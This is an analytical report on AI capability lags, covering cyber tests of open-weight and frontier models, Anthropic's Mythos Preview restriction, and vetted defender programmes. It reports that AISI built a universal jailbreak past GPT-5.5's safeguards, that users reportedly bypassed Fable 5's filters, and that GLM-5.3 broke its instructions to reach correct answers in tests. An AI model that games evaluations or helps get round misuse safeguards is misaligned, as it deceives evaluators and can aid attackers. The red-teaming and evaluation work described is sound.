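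A particular rival can take much longer to match a frontier model than the fastest rival does. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released to the public on 13 October, scored 166. That tied Claude Fable 5.1, then six weeks old, and was three points below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, eight points above Gemini 4 Argon.

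### Open-weight models are usually some months behind

A rival company that sells access to the same dangerous capability can still vet customers and block harmful requests, but no company can do that for an equally capable open-weight model once it is released. When a developer delays a release to prevent misuse, the time open-weight models take to catch up may therefore matter more than the time other leading companies take.

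Epoch AI's estimates of that lag have changed little. In October 2025, Epoch put the average since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points. For early 2026, the average was four months and the gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). Raschka's figures for individual releases vary more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. A developer planning to hold back a model cannot rely on the average, because the next open-weight release may come from one of the faster companies.

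Raschka measured a gap of three months on 3 December 2026, the day a trend line had projected it would reach zero. Dborin (2026) had drawn that line in June, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, using the lags on an Artificial Analysis index. Dborin doubted the projection even then, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months throughout.

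Long trends of this kind also depend on which benchmarks are used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure all historical models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. For example, the index that yaroslavvb used consists of tests hard enough for today's models, and models from 2023 score so low on it that their order is partly noise.

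The choice of test matters even for a single model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and yaroslavvb, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) each compared it with earlier closed models.

| What the tests covered | Closed model it equalled | Months behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, one public index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
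| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 | AISI |
| General ability, government tests | GPT-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI |
| Long attacks on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 | AISI |

An open-weight model is also not immediately usable on a home computer. Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A hold could therefore delay home use for longer than it delays use by a criminal group that can rent a large server.

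### The UK study of hacking ability

The two AISI results in the table come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose because each was a candidate for the most capable at hacking when it was released.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a weak cipher. It rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about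 as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released. AISI's other simulated networks gave broadly similar results.

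AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The lag has plausibly narrowed, but this is not certain because the ranges overlap, the newer one rests on two models, and the older one comes from internal tests that AISI had not published. AISI gave no margin of error for the lags. If the 70 tasks were a random sample, a score near 50% could be off by up to about 12 percentage points, although giving every model the same tasks removes some of that error from the comparison. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag near the top of AISI's newer range for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

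AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. The networks also have no defenders, and nothing happens when a model sets off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company.

The institute also warned that its results do not predict how fast open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both showed unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. Developers are most likely to hold a model back after such a jump. Lags measured during steadier progress may therefore underestimate how long rivals would take to match that model, because they would have further to go.

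Attackers may gain from low prices as well as from open weights. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. A weaker model might still succeed through repeated attempts, unless the attack requires a step it can never do.

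### Kimi K3 and the hardest step

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open-weight models had already closed the gap. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 contradicted this in early July. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

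Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, first through its own service and then as open weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and records how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

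On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. One success in ten matters if an attacker can keep trying. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The two institutes called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their overall hacking score for it is based on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what ordinary customers could get from them.

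The security-testing company Irregular ran Kimi K3's published weights on its own computers. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short tasks and the first verified success by an open-weight model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of these attacks, and closed models began to do so early in 2026. On FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find new flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified success.

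Kimi K3 was about three months behind by Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. Its lag on the most dangerous step in ExploitBench cannot be calculated yet, because it could not do that step at all. A developer holding a model back because of one ability should therefore measure how close rivals are to that ability, since relying on a general index could lead it to end the hold too early.

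### Do the tests understate open-weight models?

AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its set-up to get the best from them. Epoch, by contrast, thinks an index built on public test results overstates their ability and so makes the gap look too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones.

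*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted online, found that across 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. That difference calls for a much larger correction than the slight one AISI suggests, so the lag in general ability is probably longer than the public indexes imply. AISI's figures should be less affected because it uses its own tasks.

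Testers who check only the final answer can also give too high a score to a model that broke its instructions to reach it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks but, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions.

### Does releasing a model help rivals catch up?

Delaying a release could set rivals back by more than the measured lag if they rely on released models to catch up. The best historical evidence is still Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how models like GPT-3 spread. In that case, publication mainly helped laboratories that already had the chips to follow, while the cost of computing held back groups such as EleutherAI.

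Rivals probably learn less from a single announcement today, since every leading developer already knows that large training runs work. Keeping methods secret also seems to protect a lead for less time than it used to. OpenAI published little about how it built GPT-4 and stayed ahead for about a year after releasing it, but similarly secretive companies now match one another in weeks.

Followers also seem to need far less computing power than leaders. Epoch estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. About six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher after roughly 6 × 10²⁴, about one eightieth as many. GPT-5 took around eleven times as many as Kimi K2.5 and scored less than two points higher. Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even with a large error, Kimi K2.5 would have needed considerably less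 computing power.

Several things could explain it. Moonshot may have used better methods, some published by others, or trained its model towards the tests. It may also have used distillation, in which case the operation count leaves out the computing that another company spent on the model Moonshot copied. These figures don't show which explanations apply. Only distillation depends on a rival having access to the leader's model.

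Alpaca, Stanford's imitation of an OpenAI model, showed in 2023 that copying a model's answers (distillation) can be very cheap. People judged it mostly on short answers, so it did not show that a rival can reach the frontier that way. Irregular found that Kimi K3's remaining weakness was less in basic security knowledge than in staying reliable through long operations. Distillation might well transfer knowledge more easily than reliability, but a shortage of chips for training on long tasks could also explain the weakness.

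A better test would compare two equally capable models, one on sale and the other withheld. The closest example so far is inconclusive. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still scored just below both OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on sale, and Mythos Preview, which was not. If rivals mainly needed access, Z.ai should have caught up with GPT-5.5 noticeably sooner than with Mythos Preview. But the two models differed in ability, and other companies were also selling strong models, so Z.ai had plenty to copy from even without access to Mythos Preview.

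There is good evidence that releasing a model can help a follower, but so far little on how many months it saves. Estimates of a hold's effect should use the measured lag as the central figure and allow for a modest extension. Withholding one model does little to prevent distillation while competitors sell others nearly as good.

### Release dates are not dates of readiness

All these lags are based on public release dates. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch gives this as one reason its estimate may be too short. For example, GPT-4 had been public for 12 months when Claude 3 overtook it, but 19 months had passed since OpenAI started preparing the finished model for release.

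Companies catching up to a frontier model also delay their releases. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September, so Google took four or six weeks to match Claude Fable 5.1, depending on which release is counted.

As companies hold back finished models more often, the measured lag reflects their release policies as well as their abilities. If the leaders began to hold every model for three extra months while followers released theirs at once, the lag would shrink by up to three months without anyone learning to build models faster. This could explain part of the apparent catching up in 2026. To rule it out, researchers would need to know when each company finished its models, and companies rarely publish those dates.

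## Claude Mythos Preview: how long the 2026 restriction kept its lead

Anthropic disclosed both when its staff first used Claude Mythos Preview and when it launched the model. Together with OpenAI's release dates and the UK government's tests, those dates show fairly precisely how long the restriction kept an ability from the public.

### From internal use to public sale

| Date in 2026 | Days from announcement | Event |
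|---|---|---|
| 24 February | −42 | Anthropic gives its staff an early version |
| 26 March | −12 | A leak reveals the model |
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces it, for vetted partners only |
| 23 April | 16 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to paying customers |
| 7 May | 30 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |

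Rivals could read about Claude Mythos Preview twelve days before Anthropic officially announced it. Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable data store, and Fortune (2026) reported the contents on 26 March. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with early-access customers and called it "a step change" in performance. By the time of the official announcement, many of the Project Glasswing partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

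Anthropic meant the restriction to give defenders a head start on repairing software. The company wrote that this work might take years, while AI models would probably improve a great deal within months. On those estimates, the head start could cover only the beginning of the work.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to ChatGPT subscribers 16 days later, on 23 April, and added it to the API the next day, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026). The model was then generally available.

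Mythos Preview never went on general sale. On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Fable 5's classifiers send three kinds of requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8: those about hacking, most of those about biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation attempts. Bloomberg covered the release under the headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The release ended the restriction on most uses nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, but the restriction on hacking continued. Days later, the US government ordered a suspension that interrupted this wider access, as Quartz (2026) reported.

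### What the UK tests compared

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both companies' models on isolated exercises and on simulated networks. In each exercise, a model has to find and use a weakness in a practice system to recover hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of the network tests is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI later used to test open-weight models. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

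The brackets in this table give 95% ranges calculated from the number of attempts. They show how much luck alone could have moved each result.

| Test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exercises | 68.6% (60–77%) | 71.4% (63–80%) | – |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (7–65%) | 2 of 10 (3–56%), later 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (26–88%) |
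| Complete runs of Cooling Tower | None | None | 3 of 10 (7–65%) |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the expert exercises is within the margin of error. The ranges for that row assume 105 attempts per model, such as 21 exercises with five attempts each, because the percentages for all four models in the comparison fit that number. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three more attempts than Mythos Preview, and the gap of 2.8 points could be off by about 12 points in either direction. AISI's first report gave Mythos Preview 73%, which would have put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

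Willison (2026) pointed to the GPT-5.5 results on 30 April and noted that the model, unlike Mythos, was generally available. Schneier (2026) made the same point on 13 May in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. The Decoder wrote that the results suggested Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution.

On the day of Schneier's post, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version completed The Last Ones six times in ten and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities.

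Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a simpler explanation. AISI had first tested an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Anthropic had been giving its partners the newer version since 7 April. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched a weaker model than the one Anthropic was withholding from the public.

Six complete runs against three is still weak evidence of a difference. If two models were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large in more than a third of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is in the same direction, but it also comes from only ten attempts. The case that Mythos Preview was clearly better depends more on Epoch's collection of other tests.

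### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Adding each model's lead to its release date shows when an equally good model would have arrived at the earlier pace: late July 2026 for GPT-5.5 and early November for Mythos Preview. The gap between them was therefore about three and a half months of progress at that pace, although the intervals overlap.

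A model can be well above the trend set by past progress and still have little lead over its nearest competitor, which may be well above the trend too. Both models substantially exceeded AISI's trend, in which the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder, AISI regards hacking skill as a by-product of general improvement in programming, reasoning and working independently. Every leading developer was trying to improve those abilities, so two of them could easily make large gains in hacking in the same month.

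OpenAI also can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement. Before the release, OpenAI had spent months developing the model's safeguards with outside experts and had collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The announcement might have affected the release date, but the model almost certainly existed already, so keeping Mythos Preview secret in April would not have stopped GPT-5.5 from matching it.

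The two models looked more alike on easy tests, because a test cannot separate models that both get nearly everything right. Mythos Preview solved all six AISI exercises that would take a human expert at least eight hours, and did so on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. Epoch found a clearer difference on newer, harder tests of exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

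Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws after they got the model, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that part of the ability was public before Anthropic withheld the model, though not that the small models were equal to it, because recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than finding it. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

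The comparison of abilities also leaves out price. After the free credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, while OpenAI set GPT-5.5's API prices at $5 and $30. If both models used the same number of tokens, an attacker could make at least four attempts with GPT-5.5 for the price of one with Mythos Preview. At the success rates AISI measured, three in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 would complete about twice as many simulated attacks for the same money.

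Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class" models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. GPT-5.5's quick arrival is consistent with this forecast, which was about many companies rather than the first. The forecast also fits Epoch's trend, which would have put the best models at Mythos Preview's hacking ability in about November without the jump. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was still just below Mythos Preview in general ability, so it seems plausible that the closest followers will catch up near the start of the forecast period.

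### How much time the hold bought

The length of the lead differed by ability. For ordinary work such as programming and analysis, the restriction probably delayed public access by the full nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June. GPT-5.5 was the strongest public competitor for most of that time, and Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* says that Fable 5 made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 "feel small and dumb". Counting from the first internal use would give 15 weeks, but Anthropic's staff had only an early version in February, and some of that time was normal launch preparation.

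After 16 days, the public got GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability but had restrictions. OpenAI's classifiers blocked high-risk requests, so an ordinary customer could not simply ask GPT-5.5 to do what it had done in AISI's tests. But in six hours, AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from confirming that the final version worked. A skilled attacker might therefore have had most of the ability by late April. As of 9 June, neither company had put the full ability on general sale without blocks.

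Anthropic used the nine weeks to improve its classifiers. It reported that outside testers, paid for successful attacks, found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours. One partner tried single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. These results were better than OpenAI's in April, though the tests differed. But AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first session, and Stratechery writes that users apparently got past the safeguards shortly after release.

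On 2 June, a week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release. On 9 June it called its new safeguards robust enough. It most likely gave up on precision, though it may instead have finished the safeguards that week or lowered its standard. On 2 June it had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones it released also blocked a good deal of harmless work. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it had put a quick and safe release ahead of avoiding false alarms. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but biologists and security researchers would have met them far more often than other customers.

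If broad blocking was good enough in June, a cruder version might have allowed an earlier release of everything except hacking and biology, shortening the hold for most customers with little loss of protection. It is unclear whether that version could have withstood determined attackers in April, and OpenAI's experience that month is a reason for doubt.

### Safety, chips or publicity

Some people doubted Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction. If the real reason was a shortage of chips, Anthropic gave up little by waiting, and the case is weak evidence of what a company with enough chips would do.

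*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that sceptics wondered whether Anthropic simply could not handle the demand. Anthropic said the restriction was purely about safety, but its services had become known across the industry for being unreliable. OpenAI encouraged the doubts about capacity. The day after the announcement, it sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Measuring data centre capacity by electrical power, as is usual, OpenAI put its own at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4. The Anthropic figure was a competitor's estimate, made in a pitch to investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic was gaining ground at the time and considering going public.

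Anthropic's own terms provide better evidence. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which suggests that the earlier model was expensive to run, or at least that Anthropic had little capacity to run it. Even at the lower price, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then restore it when it had enough capacity. A general release in April would probably have faced the same capacity limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports speculation that Mythos had 10 trillion parameters, but the evidence was indirect.

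A chip shortage would explain a delay or a high price, but not why Anthropic blocked particular subjects once it started selling. If Anthropic only needed to save computing power, it could have limited how much each customer used Fable 5 and let people ask about anything.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the restriction "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell its intended victims a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic had actually promised to give partners up to $100 million in free use, not charge them that amount. Altman also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, and he has issued similar warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* cites a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat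 to humanity's continued existence.

Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes a pattern of "Scare, hype, release" going back seven years to GPT-2. The sequence of events fits that pattern. Anthropic announced a dangerous model, received enormous attention, filed confidentially to go public about a week before 9 June, and then released a version to everyone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes the timing of the filing and quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards.

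A sincere safety decision would have produced the same sequence, so the dates cannot settle the question. The independent tests are better evidence. If the danger had been mostly hype, testers should have found an ordinary model, but AISI and Epoch both found a large jump. Mowshowitz similarly argues that OpenAI acted on general caution with GPT-2 in 2019 because it did not know what people would do with the model, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific software.

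Safety is the best explanation for the restriction on hacking. Capacity probably affected how soon and how widely Anthropic could sell everything else. The publicity was valuable whether or not Anthropic wanted it. A company that gains customers and investors by withholding a model loses less by being cautious than is assumed in models of AI races.

### Did the hold change what OpenAI did?

OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about how widely to share such models. When it launched GPT-5.5, it argued for "democratized model access", saying that hacking ability would spread anyway and that many defenders should be able to use it. It rated the model's hacking ability "High" on its own risk scale, below "Critical". It therefore sold a filtered version to everyone and let approved defenders apply for less restricted versions.

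One of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was limited to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI began offering it on 7 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI was now choosing some of its customers, a practice its chief executive had mocked when Anthropic did it. The model allowed more security work than the public version but still refused some tasks, such as writing malicious software. A source familiar with the model told Axios that its abilities were roughly on par with those of Mythos.

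OpenAI could have arrived at vetting independently rather than by copying Anthropic, since both companies faced the same danger. It had added safeguards specific to hacking with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and when it launched GPT-5.5 it was already limiting an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to organisations that defend critical infrastructure. The announcement of Mythos Preview may have made OpenAI stricter, or made customers more willing to go through the checks, but the public record is not enough to separate those effects from OpenAI's existing plans.

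Anthropic moved at least as far in the other direction. In April it gave a few dozen organisations the whole model and everyone else no access. In June it sold a filtered version to the public and kept the less restricted one for vetted users, much as OpenAI had been doing since April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Penn describing the filters as "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so Anthropic's public version was probably stricter than OpenAI's. Competition may have sped up this change, but Anthropic had said from the start that it eventually wanted to release models of this class to all its users.

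## Vetted-access programmes: who got in and what they fixed

Anthropic and OpenAI reserved their models' strongest hacking abilities for approved users to give defenders a head start. Both companies and some of their partners have since published figures on the results. By November 2026 defenders had found tens of thousands of possible flaws, but far fewer had been fixed.

### From application to approved use

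OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), individuals pass an automated identity check, while a smaller number of organisations work directly with the company to get more permissive models.

The misuse classifiers block less for approved users, who can get help analysing malware, checking code for flaws and testing fixes. They still block requests to steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems.

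OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a published flaw in a web framework. When a user asked for a program to demonstrate the flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered harmless checks instead. With approved access, it wrote and ran the program but would not use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialists, prepared that attack and tried it on a test service.

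An identity check establishes who a user is, but not who owns the website they are targeting. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access depends on knowing more about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised. For now, it relies on legal declarations, monitoring and account security. It required individual users to adopt physical security keys from 1 September. It may also restrict uses that leave it no records to inspect.

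In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved users the general model without the separate classifiers, and Red gives them models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the models in each tier carried out requests involving advanced attack techniques.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
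|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Switching off the classifiers made almost no difference here because the general model refuses such requests. OpenAI drew this test from the most sensitive security work, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. Red mostly gives users permission rather than ability, since GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general model on two of OpenAI's four skill tests and lost on the other two. Someone who got past the general model's refusals would have much of the same ability.

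Anthropic began by choosing which organisations got access itself. Since June, it has offered Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members and the filtered Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also started a Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some blocks for security professionals.

Glasswing had about 50 members in April, and Anthropic added about 150 on 2 June, provided they met its security requirements. By September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using OpenAI's Daybreak, according to the company's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

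### Five counts for one browser

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed account of repairs. The figures cited for Firefox range from 3 to 423 because they measure different things. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reconciles most of them. One figure, 22, comes from *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

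| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 | Entries in the public catalogue of flaws that credit Anthropic, for bugs its staff had sent to Mozilla earlier |
| 22 | Flaws that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in two weeks |
| 271 | Flaws that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 |
| 316 | Flaws that Mozilla found by any method and grouped into three catalogue entries for Firefox 150 |
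| 423 | All security flaws that Mozilla fixed in April, including 41 that outsiders reported |

Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found. The model's total for April was probably about 310, because Mozilla also attributes roughly a third of another 111 fixes to it. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. An attacker would usually still need to combine several flaws to take over the browser.

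Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026. The rise to 423 came partly from a system Mozilla had spent the preceding weeks building, which set a model to work on one file at a time, tested each suspected flaw automatically and removed duplicates. Mozilla developed the system with Opus 4.6, which was already finding serious bugs, and then switched to the new model, Mythos Preview. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. To separate Mythos Preview's effect from the system's, Mozilla would have to run the finished system on the same code with only a public model.

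### Repairs fell behind

Six weeks after Glasswing launched, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no total for how many of these flaws its partners had fixed.

The record is better for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the reports and patches as of 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

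| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

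In May, Anthropic could reasonably say it was too early to judge, because software companies customarily allow 90 days before publishing a flaw and most of its reports were newer than that. By November, every report from the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, at least 967 of the 1,596 had no recorded repair. Some of the reports were probably mistaken, and Anthropic says it misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them, but counting errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

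Anthropic also said that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs already patched, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported. The typical wait across all reports must be much longer.

Repair was the main bottleneck, but reviewers also lacked time to check the model's findings. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. They confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers after this review. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

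These delays give attackers time to exploit unpatched flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people were finding the same flaws independently, attackers could find them too while reports were queued. A published patch also protects users only once they install it, and the dashboard does not measure whether they have.

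These figures suggest that defenders made only partial use of the head start. By 22 May, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for 45 days and OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 for a month. The count of 97 patches may understate the benefit if the worst flaws were fixed first, since one repair to a widely used program can protect more people than a hundred minor ones. But withholding a model for longer would achieve little unless the people who repair software can work faster.

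### Sending engineers as well as reports

OpenAI addressed the repair problem more directly in June, when it started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on a project, checks the model's findings and writes patches for the maintainers to approve. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 37 accepted patches from the first 19 projects. By early November, Trail of Bits had counted 2,055 issues in 72 projects. Its engineers had written patches for 679, and maintainers had accepted 472. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page gives slightly lower numbers, probably because OpenAI compiled them earlier.

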